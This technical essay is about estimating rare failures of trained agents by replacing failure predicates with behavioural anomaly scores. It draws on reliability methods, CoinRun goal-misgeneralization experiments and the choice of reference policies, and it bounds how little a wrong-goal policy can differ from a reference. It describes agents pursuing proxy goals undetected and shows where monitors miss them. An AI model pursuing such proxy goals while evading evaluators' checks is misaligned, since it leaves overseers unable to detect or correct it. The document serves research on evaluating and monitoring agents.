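# Using behavioural anomaly scores in place of failure predicates when estimating rare failures

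## What a rare-event estimate needs, and why replace the failure predicate

Rare-event estimation uses statistics and simulation to estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting. Structural engineers developed some of its main methods to work out how likely a tall building or a bridge is to fail in an earthquake, and researchers have since applied them to aircraft collision avoidance, driverless cars, robots and language models. Each field uses much the same setup, with a system, a simulator that feeds it random conditions, and a test that marks each simulated run as a failure or not. The result is an estimate of how often the system fails under those conditions.

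Somebody has to write the failure predicate, the test for whether a run failed, before the simulation starts. This is easy enough for a bridge, but it can be the weak point when evaluating a trained agent, because training may have produced a wrong goal that nobody thought to test for. One possible alternative is to replace the predicate with an anomaly score, a number that is larger the less a run resembles some reference behaviour. The reference is a set of runs that the evaluators treat as normal, or a model fitted to those runs. The evaluators then estimate how often runs score high, though it is hard to establish how closely that relates to how often the agent fails.

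### The quantity, and what it costs to count

A run, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions from one episode of an agent in an environment. Let E be the set of runs that count as failures by the standard the evaluators care about. The quantity of interest is the true failure rate

p = P(τ ∈ E),

where the probability covers everything that varies from run to run: the starting state, the environment, any randomness in the agent's own choices. So p always belongs to an assumed distribution of conditions. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the random inputs from the environment disturbances, and let the modeller take their likelihoods from expert knowledge or from data. If the modeller gives some condition zero probability, then failures that need that condition add nothing to p, however bad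 they would be in the field.

The obvious estimator runs the agent N times independently and reports the share of failures. Each run contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, so a single run has variance p(1 − p) and the average of N runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. The average is right in expectation. For a small probability, though, what matters is the size of the error compared with p itself, so divide the standard deviation by p:

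relative error = √((1 − p) / (pN)).

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, derives this formula and gives the example of p = 10⁻⁴, where a relative error of 10% takes a million runs. At p = 10⁻⁵ the same accuracy takes about ten million. When p is small, the expression is close to 1/√(pN), and pN is the expected number of failures, so 10% accuracy requires about a hundred failures however small p is. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), the baseline policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, fails at a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. That is one failure in roughly 2,800 simulated runs, so a hundred failures would take about 280,000.

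The formula doesn't depend on how complicated the system is, so, as Zuev remarks, practitioners often use direct simulation to check more sophisticated methods. Its only drawback is the 1/p term, which becomes large when failures are rare.

Putting an upper bound on a failure rate takes fewer runs than estimating it. If the failure rate were p₀, the chance of N runs without a failure would be (1 − p₀)^N, which for p₀ = 10⁻⁵ drops below 5% once N passes about 300,000. (Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, to give a bound of 2·exp(−2Np₀²) for the same situation, but it is far too loose here and would require some 18 billion runs.) So evaluators who only want to show that failures are rarer than one in a hundred thousand can sometimes do it by brute force. To show that they are rarer than one in a billion, they would need three billion runs without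 a failure. Failures that rare can still matter. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with more than a billion people running agents at the same time, a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

Corso and colleagues divide the testing of a black-box system (one whose internal workings the tester cannot or does not inspect) into three tasks. Falsification means finding any run τ in E. Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the most probable run in E. Failure probability estimation means computing P(τ ∈ E).

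Finding a failure, even the most likely one, does not establish the failure rate. A successful attack on a language model shows that a failure exists but, as Yang and colleagues note, not how often the model fails in ordinary use. The most probable failing run might have a probability of 10⁻¹² and belong to a family of a million similar runs with a combined probability of 10⁻⁶. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, add that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. A search that finds no failure is also hard to interpret. A Stanford AI Lab blog post lists among the field's open problems how confident anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

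E appears in the definition of every one of these tasks. In Corso and colleagues' procedure, the tester defines the safety property before choosing a search algorithm, preferably in a formal language so that a computer can evaluate it on any run. One of their examples, from aviation, is that two aircraft must never be both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. This is about as good as a predicate gets, because it is short and unambiguous and stands for something that everyone involved wants to avoid.

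A formal property of this kind also has a graded version, called robustness. A large positive value means the run never came near a violation, a small positive value means a near miss, and a negative value means a violation and indicates roughly how bad it was. Safety validation therefore already uses scores, but robustness measures distance to a failure that somebody has already defined.

### Where the methods use the predicate

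Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies it to a car approaching a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing. A solver controls the environment, mainly the pedestrian, and learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error on a numerical reward) to produce the most probable sequence of states and environment actions that ends in E, the set of states in which the car hits the pedestrian. The simulator's step function returns a flag for whether the new state is in E, and the function that ends an episode checks E again. The reward also depends on E. The solver is penalised for each unlikely action, receives no penalty on reaching E, and receives a large penalty if time runs out without a collision. Koren and Kochenderfer make this last penalty grow with the distance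 between car and pedestrian, which speeds up learning but only makes sense if one knows beforehand that the failure to look for is a collision.

Importance sampling estimates p itself. Write d(τ) for the ordinary probability of a run. Instead of drawing runs from d, the tester draws them from another distribution h, the proposal, under which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so:

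p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ w(τᵢ) · 1{τᵢ ∈ E}, with w(τ) = d(τ)/h(τ).

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it doesn't, so the estimator depends directly on the failure predicate. A failing run that the proposal makes a thousand times more common gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimate is unbiased as long as h gives some probability to every failing run that could ordinarily occur. The weights simplify in the sequential version of Delecki and colleagues, because the environment's dynamics and the agent's policy appear in both d and h and cancel. This leaves a product of ratios, one per time step, between the ordinary and the altered probability of the disturbance.

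The ideal proposal draws only failing runs, in their natural proportions, and gives an estimate with no variance. Building it requires knowing p, so people search for an approximation instead, and they usually need the predicate again to tell which runs the proposal should favour. A proposal that covers one way of failing but neglects another can give a misleading estimate. Suppose failures arise by two routes with probabilities 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the proposal almost never produces runs by the second. A typical estimate will then be near 6 × 10⁻⁶, and nothing in the data will suggest a problem until a run by the neglected route appears with a very large weight.

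Yang and colleagues, who call this under-coverage, have the newest results for language models. They build the proposal by adjusting the model's weights and test it on more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, using two small models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting that was easiest to verify, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, they report that the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than direct simulation, even counting training. On the smaller model, 128 samples per estimate gave a 95th-percentile error that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, which is much better than having no estimate for events this rare but still far above 10%.

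Subset simulation, also known as splitting, reaches the failure set by stages. Zuev traces it to Siu-Kui Au and James Beck, whose *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) applied it to structures under random shaking. The idea is to put a series of larger sets around E, each inside the one before, and to write the small probability as a product of larger ones:

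p = P(E₁) · P(E₂ | E₁) · … · P(E | E_L).

To get the sets, the tester needs a graded response g(τ), with failure defined as g above some critical value. The algorithm starts with, say, a thousand ordinary runs and ranks them by g. None is likely to be a failure, but some come closer than others. The value of g that separates the top tenth from the rest becomes the first intermediate threshold, so the first factor in the product is 0.1 by construction. The algorithm then uses a Markov chain method to build the population back up to a thousand. It takes a surviving run, makes a small random change to the inputs, and keeps the change if the result is plausible under the ordinary distribution and still above the threshold. It ranks the new population, takes the top tenth, and repeats the process until at least a tenth of the current population are failures. After L levels the estimate is 0.1^L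 times the share of failures at the last level.

Zuev works through an example where the sum of two independent standard normal variables is known to exceed 9 with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Subset simulation with 1,000 samples per level took nine levels and 9,100 samples in total, and estimated the probability as 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. This single estimate is 58% too high, but direct simulation would need around 10¹² samples to get within 10%, and with 9,100 it would almost certainly return zero.

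The conditional probabilities don't have to be a tenth. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3. If they are too small, every level is a rare-event problem of its own, and if they are too large, there are too many levels. The estimate also has a small bias, of order 1/N, which *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) treats as negligible next to the random error. The same paper points out a more serious assumption, that the intermediate sets continuously approach the shape of the real failure set. If runs with intermediate values of g are not on the way to failure, the algorithm moves towards the wrong region.

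The failure predicate sets the critical value at the top level and determines when the algorithm stops. The intermediate levels also depend on it, because g measures closeness to the failure that the predicate describes.

### Failures that a predicate misses

All this works for aircraft separation, but much less well for a kind of failure that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced in CoinRun, a simple arcade-style game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put it in random accessible places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end, handling the obstacles as competently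 as before.

Running to the right is a proxy goal here, meaning that it matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it under some other conditions. A state is decisive when the two goals require different actions, such as when the coin is on a ledge overhead and the agent can either jump for it or keep running. Because every coin in training was at the far end, training included almost no decisive states, and so almost nothing to correct the proxy.

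Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and define it with two probability distributions over runs. One is a mixture of agents, each of which optimises some reward function. The other is a mixture of devices, their term for policies that optimise nothing in particular. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the changed environment and its runs there are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. In other words, it performs badly but still appears to pursue a goal. Nobody can compute the mixtures for most environments, and Langosco and colleagues check the definition on a small gridworld where they can.

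*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization without depending on reinforcement learning. The model must be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, and its behaviour must be consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one. Provisionally, a model is "capable" if a little tuning would make it perform well. The paper adds this capability condition to the earlier definition. If the model could not have pursued the intended goal, the paper counts the case as a failure of capability.

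Their running example shows why the distinction matters. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot round the course and collected so many penalties that it would have scored better by doing nothing. The stuck agent looks broken, but the agent following the bad bot looks much as it did in training.

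Now suppose evaluators of the CoinRun agent had written the predicate "hit a monster", which is a sensible thing to worry about in a game full of monsters. The agent can run past the coin, clear every monster and finish at the wall, and the predicate stays false throughout. To put illustrative numbers on it, let one level in 50,000 have a displaced coin and let the agent miss half of those coins. Then p is 10⁻⁵ for missed coins alone, and a well-run importance sampler with the monster predicate will return a precise estimate of something else. Langosco and colleagues could count the failure because they had set it up. They tallied runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it missed the coin and reached the end. (It did not miss every coin. Even an agent that cannot see the coin bumps into it now and then, and theirs missed somewhat fewer than that.)

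In CoinRun, the right predicate was available all along, because the agent either scored 10 or didn't. This is part of what makes the game useful, since anyone can check a proposed method against known failures. The predicate works because the game's reward still matches what its designers wanted after the coin moves. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, this isn't so clear. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether those runs are failures depends on whether the designers cared about lines or about yellow things, and the training reward didn't distinguish between the two. Shah and colleagues include the language model InstructGPT among their cases, where the misgeneralized goal is to be informative even when that is harmful. The intended standard is to be helpful,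 truthful and harmless, and a simulator can't check that by looking up a value at the end of a run.

### The substitution

Wherever a method tests whether τ ∈ E, the proposal is to test instead whether

S(τ) ≥ γ,

where S is the anomaly score and γ a threshold. A run that reaches the threshold is an alarm.

The existing methods need no changes to use an anomaly score S. Delecki and colleagues already write failure as f(τ) ≥ γ for an evaluation function f, which in their simplest example depends on how far a pendulum has swung from the vertical. Replacing f with S turns the failure condition into an alarm condition, S(τ) ≥ γ. Adaptive stress testing then looks for the most probable run that sets off an alarm, and importance sampling takes a weighted average of alarms. Subset simulation raises the threshold on S in stages, which works as well with a learned score as with a physical measurement.

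What does change is the quantity. The methods used to estimate p = P(τ ∈ E), or at least the probability of whatever part of E somebody had managed to write down. They now estimate the alarm rate,

q = P(S(τ) ≥ γ).

More runs reduce the error in the estimate of q, but not the difference between q and p. The two can differ because some odd runs are harmless and some failures may look ordinary. Even if q equals p, every alarm could be false, because harmless oddities may happen to be as common as the failures that the score misses. So a precise estimate of q is not evidence about p unless the evaluators also know the share of non-failing runs that set off an alarm (the false-alarm rate, α) and the share of true failures that do (the recall, r).

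Yang and colleagues considered something close to this substitution and decided against it. They argue that a learned score can define the event only if its threshold separates event runs from all other runs across the whole relevant space, and that there is hardly any data to learn this from, since an event of probability p occurs about once in 1/p ordinary runs. They keep a yes-or-no definition of the event and use a separate signal only to steer the search. If that signal also favours runs that aren't events, the definition counts those runs as zero afterwards, and the only harm is some wasted samples. When an anomaly score both steers the search and defines the event, nothing removes its false positives, so they are all counted in the estimate.

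Half of the objection does not apply to an anomaly score, which learns from ordinary runs and needs no failures. The other half applies more strongly, because nothing in the fitting ties a high score to failure. Still, their alternative only helps people who can write a definition of the failure. An evaluator can think to ask whether an agent deleted important data, but people mostly think to ask whether it has learned to run to the right after they have watched it do so.

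An agent that runs past a displaced coin makes the same sort of jumps toward the same destination as it did on every training level. Only the coin's position is unusual, and that is a feature of the level, not of the agent's behaviour. A score computed from actions alone might therefore detect nothing. A score computed from everything on the screen might detect the coin's odd position, and an anomaly-detection experiment in CoinRun can check whether it does. But that score could then be just as high for an agent that stopped and fetched the coin.

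## Choosing the behaviour that counts as normal

Evaluators have to choose the reference behaviour that an anomaly score compares each run with. For the CoinRun agent, they could use its own runs on the training levels, or only the runs in which it got the coin. They could run a second policy on the test levels, such as an expert or an earlier version of the agent. They could also train many agents independently and treat whatever most of them do as normal. The choice can change whether a run in which the agent passes a displaced coin looks anomalous.

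### Novel levels and novel behaviour

Suppose the reference assigns a probability p_ref(τ) to every run (not to be confused with p, the failure rate). A run consists of a start state s₀, an action a₀, the next state s₁, and so on. If the policy picks each action from the current state, and the environment produces each new state from the last state and action, then

log p_ref(τ) = log μ(s₀) + Σ log π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

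Here μ is the distribution of start states, π_ref is the reference policy and P describes the environment's dynamics. The simplest anomaly score is −log p_ref(τ), which is large for improbable runs. Only the π_ref term concerns the agent's choices.

Evaluators can expose a proxy goal with a held-out shift, a change in the environment that they kept out of training. Moving the coin is a shift in the start state. Suppose, as before, that one level in 50,000 has a displaced coin, and that the reference includes such levels in that proportion. The start-state term then adds about 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 50,000) to the score of every run on a displaced-coin level, whatever the agent does. If the reference has no such levels, as in the original CoinRun training, a strict model gives all these runs a probability of zero and so an infinite score.

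Other shifts affect the dynamics term. Langosco and colleagues also tested their agent on levels where it could pass through the end wall, and it did so all 114 times it got there. A model of the training dynamics would give a very low probability to walking through a wall, even for an agent with the right goal that happened to push against it.

The action term depends on whose policy is the reference. Suppose the agent can either jump for the coin or keep running, and the reference is a model of its own behaviour in training. That model might give running on a probability of 0.95 and jumping 0.01, so running on adds 0.05 to the score and jumping adds 4.6. With the 10.8 from the unusual level, an agent that ignores the coin scores about 10.9 and one that goes for it scores about 15.4. The numbers are invented, but fetching the coin should score as more anomalous than ignoring it when the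 reference policy always goes right.

Robot experiments show the two kinds of novelty mixing. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used only successful runs as their reference for tasks such as folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They then changed the starting conditions by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula next to it, or by giving a green towel to a robot that had trained with white and grey ones. Most of their scores did worse with thresholds from the original conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. To correct this, they set the thresholds using successful runs from the changed conditions. Unfamiliar objects may not fully explain the worse results, because the robots also moved more slowly and jerkily in the new conditions, even when they succeeded. However, the original thresholds still worked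 well when Xu and colleagues moved a simulated camera up by 10 cm partway through a run.

### Running the reference on the same levels

Evaluators can separate the two kinds of novelty by using the same levels for both policies. Let π be the tested policy and p_π(τ) the probability that it produces a given run. Subtracting the reference's log probability for the same run in the same environment gives

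log p_π(τ) − log p_ref(τ) = Σ [log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)].

The start-state and dynamics terms are the same for both policies, so they cancel, much as the dynamics cancelled in the importance weights of Delecki and colleagues. This leaves a sum over the agent's decisions. Evaluators can compute it without knowing μ or P, but they need the probability that each policy gives to each action.

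If evaluators can't get those probabilities, they can run both policies on each level and compare the results. Corso and colleagues write a run as a fixed function of the disturbances, s = f(x), for a given system and environment, so replaying the same disturbances with another policy gives a matched run. This comparison is less exact, because once the two policies take different actions, they are in different places and may meet different obstacles. A policy that chooses actions at random will also behave differently on a second attempt, so evaluators would need several reference runs per level to see how much variation is ordinary.

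Matching levels doesn't help if the reference is the tested agent. A copy of the agent on the same level makes the same choices, apart from chance, and the sum above is exactly zero. So the agent's own behaviour can serve as a reference only across different levels, which brings back the start-state and dynamics terms.

### The agent's own runs, and why filtering them doesn't help

The agent's own runs are attractive because they take almost no effort to collect. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran their trained CoinRun agent on ordinary levels and recorded, among other things, the probability it assigned to its most likely action at each step. They then tested it on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and treated a step as unfamiliar if that probability fell below a chosen percentile of the recorded values.

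A reference like this is good for finding behaviour that has changed since training. The sphere-visiting agent that got stuck when its view was upside down should stand out against its own earlier runs, because it used to move around the whole map. But anything the agent already did in training counts as normal, including whatever it did to pursue a proxy goal.

Keeping only successful runs doesn't solve this problem in CoinRun, though it makes sense for robots, since a run in which the gripper drops the object shouldn't help to define normal. In CoinRun, the filter removes only the runs in which the agent died or got stuck. If the agent made 10,000 training runs and failed in 500, the filter leaves 9,500 runs to the right-hand wall, where the coin happened to be.

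Those 9,500 runs contain no evidence about which goal produced them. On the training levels, an agent that wants the coin and an equally skilful agent that wants to go right succeed equally often, so filtering for success doesn't change the chance that a run came from one or the other. The reference is contaminated because it counts pursuit of the proxy goal as normal. Human demonstrations on the same levels have the same problem, because a recording shows the demonstrator running to the right even if they were trying to reach the coin.

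The filter can remove runs only if the training levels include some decisive states. Even then it is imperfect. Suppose the coin is displaced in 2% of levels, and so in 200 of the 10,000 runs, and an agent that goes right misses the coin in half of these. The filter removes those 100 runs but keeps the other 100, in which the agent bumped into the coin by accident.

Adding decisive states can help more in training than in filtering. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. But in their maze experiments, where they placed the reward, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the upper right corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A few decisive states in the training data therefore don't guarantee that the agent has learned the right goal or that its successful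 runs are a clean reference.

Contamination can also be partial. In another of their games, an agent collects keys and gets a reward for each chest it opens with a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a sensible way to play. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This behaviour would count as normal under a reference built from successful training runs. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen, and a score might well pick that up. Evaluators would then have found a symptom of the wrong goal, but only because the agent also mistook the displayed keys for ones it could collect.

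### A second policy

Comparing the tested agent with an expert that actually pursues the coin avoids the contamination. On a level with a displaced coin, the expert turns towards the coin and the tested agent doesn't. Because both are on the same level, the level's strangeness doesn't affect the comparison.

Evaluators first need an expert, however. Trinh and colleagues trained one on levels with randomly placed coins. They used it to advise the original agent, not as an anomaly reference, but a reference policy would need the same training. That training requires access to the test environment, which they describe as unrealistic for most applications when discussing some other policies they trained there. It also requires a reward that is correct on those levels. Evaluators who have such a reward can use it to count the missed coins directly and don't need an anomaly score.

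The argument is weaker when the expert is a person, or a slow and expensive system that people already trust. Such an expert can show what to do in a situation even if nobody has written down what counts as failure, so the comparison uses a standard that exists only in the expert's behaviour. But the evaluators still have to choose the situations and have the expert handle each one, which limits how many rare conditions they can cover.

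Using an earlier version of the tested system as the reference takes much less compute, because it needs no new training. It is a natural choice for finding out what an update has changed. But if both versions have learned to go right, they will run past the same coins, and the comparison will not reveal the failure.

### Differential stress testing

Aviation researchers have turned this kind of comparison into a search method. Large transport aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It has performed very well, but its nuisance alerts would increase dramatically as air traffic grew, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), so the US Federal Aviation Administration developed a replacement, ACAS X. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched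 for encounters in which a prototype of ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't.

Their method runs two simulators side by side that are identical except for the collision avoidance system. At each step, a search algorithm chooses a random seed and gives it to both. As long as the two systems behave alike, the seed produces the same random events in both simulators. Once the systems diverge, the same seed can produce different events, because the events depend on each simulator's state.

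The search maximises a reward that extends the one from ordinary adaptive stress testing. The reward includes a bonus if the aircraft with ACAS X have a near mid-air collision, and an equal penalty if the aircraft with TCAS have one. If the ACAS X simulation ends without a near collision, the reward is reduced in proportion to the miss distance, the aircraft's smallest separation. If the TCAS simulation ends safely, the reward increases with its miss distance. As in the ordinary method, the reward is also higher for likelier events, now in both simulators.

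Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting encounters drawn from a statistical model of US airspace. Each search took three hours on one processor, twice as long as the ordinary method, and all the searches together took about 8,100 processor-hours. They kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each search. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained near mid-air collisions, and those 28 came from ten starting encounters. In one, the two aircraft were approaching each other vertically at more than 70 feet per second each. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could respond. It then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which brought them back together. The TCAS simulation produced no alert and no near collision. Lee and colleagues judged these encounters to be operationally rare and considered ACAS X much safer overall.

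Comparison with the baseline shows that a better outcome was possible in the encounters found, whereas a search against ACAS X alone could return encounters that no system could have resolved. But the method still depends on a failure predicate, which it applies in each of the two simulators to check for a near mid-air collision. It also uses the miss distance in each simulator to guide the search. Lee and colleagues added a penalty for encounters in which a pilot accelerates hard against the system's advice, because the ACAS X team already knew about those and wanted to find other kinds.

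One could remove the predicate and reward the search for finding any difference between the two systems' advice. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts, so this search would probably return many ordinary encounters in which ACAS X was working as intended. Keeping the predicate concentrates the search on differences that end in failure.

The method can miss failures that the two systems share, because the bonus and the penalty cancel when both end in a near collision. Lee and colleagues wanted to leave these failures out because they were deciding whether to replace one system with the other, but the omission would be a serious gap for someone looking for a proxy goal that an agent shares with its predecessor. The method also doesn't estimate a failure rate. The search selects the highest-scoring paths, so 28 in 27,000 can't be read as the frequency of near collisions.

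### A population of agents

Training a whole population might reduce the risk of a shared flaw. If twenty agents come from separate training runs, and nineteen turn towards the coin while the tested agent runs past it, the evaluators have a strong reason to investigate. They don't need an expert or a correct reward on the test levels to make this comparison.

Separate training runs may not produce independent mistakes. Langosco and colleagues consistently found the same wrong goals when they repeated training with different random seeds. Their CoinRun agents all trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and a new seed doesn't change that. In a population like this, an agent that goes for the coin would be the anomalous one. Evaluators would have a better chance of producing agents that disagree if they varied the training levels as well as the seeds. They could change many features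 at once without knowing which ones matter, but this only works if the coin's position is among them.

Each training run in those experiments took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so twenty agents would take about 600 hours. That is practical for a game, but when training is a project's main expense, nobody is likely to repeat it twenty times just for comparison.

A varied population also has a drawback, because it makes more kinds of behaviour normal. The mixture of goal-directed agents that Langosco and colleagues used to define goal misgeneralization is an extreme case, since in the small gridworld it includes an agent for every square that could be a goal. With that mixture as the reference, −log p is 10.5 for a policy that finds the goal after it has moved, 14.1 for one that goes to the old location, and 72 for an incompetent one that gets lost. Longer routes also raise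 these numbers, so the small gap between the two competent policies may not mean much. A threshold of 20 would flag the incompetent policy but miss the one with the wrong goal, because one of the agents in the mixture heads for the same square.

### How much a mixed reference hides

A short calculation shows how little contamination it takes. Let a fraction λ of the reference runs come from a policy A, and the rest from other policies. The reference probability of any run is then at least λ times its probability under A, so

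−log p_ref(τ) ≤ −log p_A(τ) + log(1/λ).

Mixing in other behaviour can therefore raise the score of one of A's runs by at most log(1/λ) above what it would be if A were the entire reference. This limit is 3.0 if one agent in twenty in the population has the wrong goal, and 4.6 if one run in a hundred in the reference comes from such an agent. Both are well below the 10.8 that came from the displaced coin alone. The bound holds for exact log probabilities, but a learned score may behave differently.

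*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) provides some evidence about a learned score. Its method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to restore clean data from noisy copies. The method was designed mainly for images, but in a small additional study Javid and colleagues applied it to recorded movements of three simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). The recordings come from D4RL, a public collection that labels them random, medium or expert according to the quality of the policy. A fourth category, medium-replay, mixes runs from the training of a medium-quality policy. Javid and colleagues used models trained on one category to score short stretches of runs from the others.

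They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unusual runs scoring above a threshold against the share of reference runs above it, as the threshold is lowered. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual run scores higher than a randomly chosen reference run, with ties counting as half. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank the reference runs as more unusual.

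| Reference | Runs to detect | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Random | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Medium | Medium-replay | 0.869 | 0.991 | 0.940 |
| Medium | Expert | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Medium-replay | Random | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Medium-replay | Medium | 0.513 | 0.579 | 0.516 |
| Medium-replay | Expert | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.882 |

Random movement is easy to detect against either reference. Medium-quality runs are close to undetectable against the medium-replay reference because, as Javid and colleagues explain, it contains a sub-population of similar runs. When medium-quality runs are the reference instead, the same score detects medium-replay runs much better, presumably because many of them are clumsy runs that a medium-quality policy wouldn't produce.

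The score also flags expert runs, with AUROCs from 0.882 to 1.000, even though these runs are better than any in the reference. It responds to unfamiliar behaviour, whether good or bad. An agent scored against its earlier version could therefore set off as many alarms if it had improved as if it had got worse.

These results reflect differences in behaviour more than in environment, since each comparison keeps the same body and physics. However, the policies differ in how well they perform a task, not in the goal they pursue. Telling a random policy from a medium one is also far easier than telling a coin-seeker from an agent that goes right. Those two may differ at only one decisive state, which would limit how well any score could separate them. AUROC is also a rather lenient measure for rare failures, because it takes every threshold into account, while an estimate of a one-in-100,000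 event depends on the few highest scores.

Evaluators with several references would probably do better to score each run against each reference separately than to pool them. Adding the agent's own training runs to an expert's runs makes running past the coin normal again. Separate scores would show that the same run is ordinary for the agent but strange for the expert. However, each additional reference adds false alarms.

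## Checking whether a wrong-goal policy could depart from the reference

An agent with a proxy goal may behave exactly like a correctly trained one until it reaches a decisive state, such as a point in a CoinRun level where it must either jump for the coin or run past it. If few runs reach such a state, the agent's alarm rate can't differ much from the reference's. This limit holds for every anomaly score and follows from elementary probability.

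### Two policies on the same random draws

Suppose the tested policy and the reference policy play levels from the same distribution, under the same dynamics. Let D be the set of decisive states, where a state includes the contents of the policy's memory, if it has one. Suppose also that the two policies have the same action probabilities in every state outside D. Inside D, each policy's action probabilities can be anything.

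Suppose we pair each run of one policy with a run of the other, using the same start state and the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The list has one number for each choice of action and one for each chance event in the environment. To pick an action, the simulator divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per action, with lengths equal to the action probabilities, and takes the action whose segment contains the random number. Outside D the two policies have the same segments, so both take the same action and the environment moves to the same next state. The two runs are therefore identical until they reach D, so either both reach it at the same step or neither does.

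Probability theorists call this a coupling. *Order Matters* (2023) defines a coupling of two distributions as a pair of random outcomes, each of which follows its own distribution when taken alone. Sharing the draws links the two runs without changing either policy's alarm rate.

Let h be the probability that a run reaches D, which is the same for both policies. When a run never reaches D, any alarm rule gives the same answer for both members of the pair, because it has the same run to judge. Only the runs that do reach D can make the alarm rates differ, so

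|q_test − q_ref| ≤ h.

Cryptographers use the same step to compare two versions of an attack. Shoup (2004) calls it the Difference Lemma in *Sequences of Games*. Let A and B be two events that coincide whenever an event F doesn't happen. The parts outside F cancel in P(A) − P(B), leaving P(A and F) − P(B and F). Both terms lie between 0 and P(F), so P(A) and P(B) differ by at most P(F). Here A and B are alarms on the two runs, and F is reaching D.

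The exact difference is also easy to write down. Let a_test and a_ref be the shares of runs reaching D that raise an alarm under each policy. Then

q_test − q_ref = h × (a_test − a_ref).

A better score can increase the term in brackets, up to a maximum of 1, but it can't change h. The limit therefore applies equally whether the score comes from a large neural network or is a count of how often the agent jumps. Because the gap is at most h at every threshold, the AUROC for telling the two policies' runs apart can't exceed 1/2 + h − h²/2, which is 0.5001 for h = 10⁻⁴.

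The bound also holds if the second policy is an imaginary agent that has the right goal and otherwise plays like the tested agent, whatever reference evaluators used to fit the score. The same argument applies to failures, so the wrong goal can add at most h to the true failure rate. The small gap in alarm rates therefore doesn't by itself mean that the score is missing failures, but evaluators have to detect a gap that small among the false alarms.

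### Policies that differ slightly everywhere

Two separately trained networks will never agree exactly outside D, so the argument must allow for small differences. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses the same-seed coupling to bound how much an update can change a policy's performance. If, in every state, the two policies choose different actions for at most a fraction δ of random seeds, the chance that they have disagreed within t steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t. For δ = 0.001 and 500 steps, this bound is 39%, which is too large to be useful.

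*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a more flexible version for one policy under two models of the environment's dynamics. It adds up the average disagreement at each step, counting only runs with no disagreement so far. The same calculation works for two policies in one environment, and the limit becomes h plus the total disagreement outside D. Over 500 steps, that total stays below 10⁻⁴ only if the average disagreement per step is under 2 × 10⁻⁷.

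A score may therefore distinguish two real networks quite easily. But outside D, the networks would differ mostly in habits such as jumping a little early, and two coin-seeking agents trained with different seeds would also differ in this way. A high alarm rate caused by such habits isn't evidence of a wrong goal.

### What a small gap costs in runs

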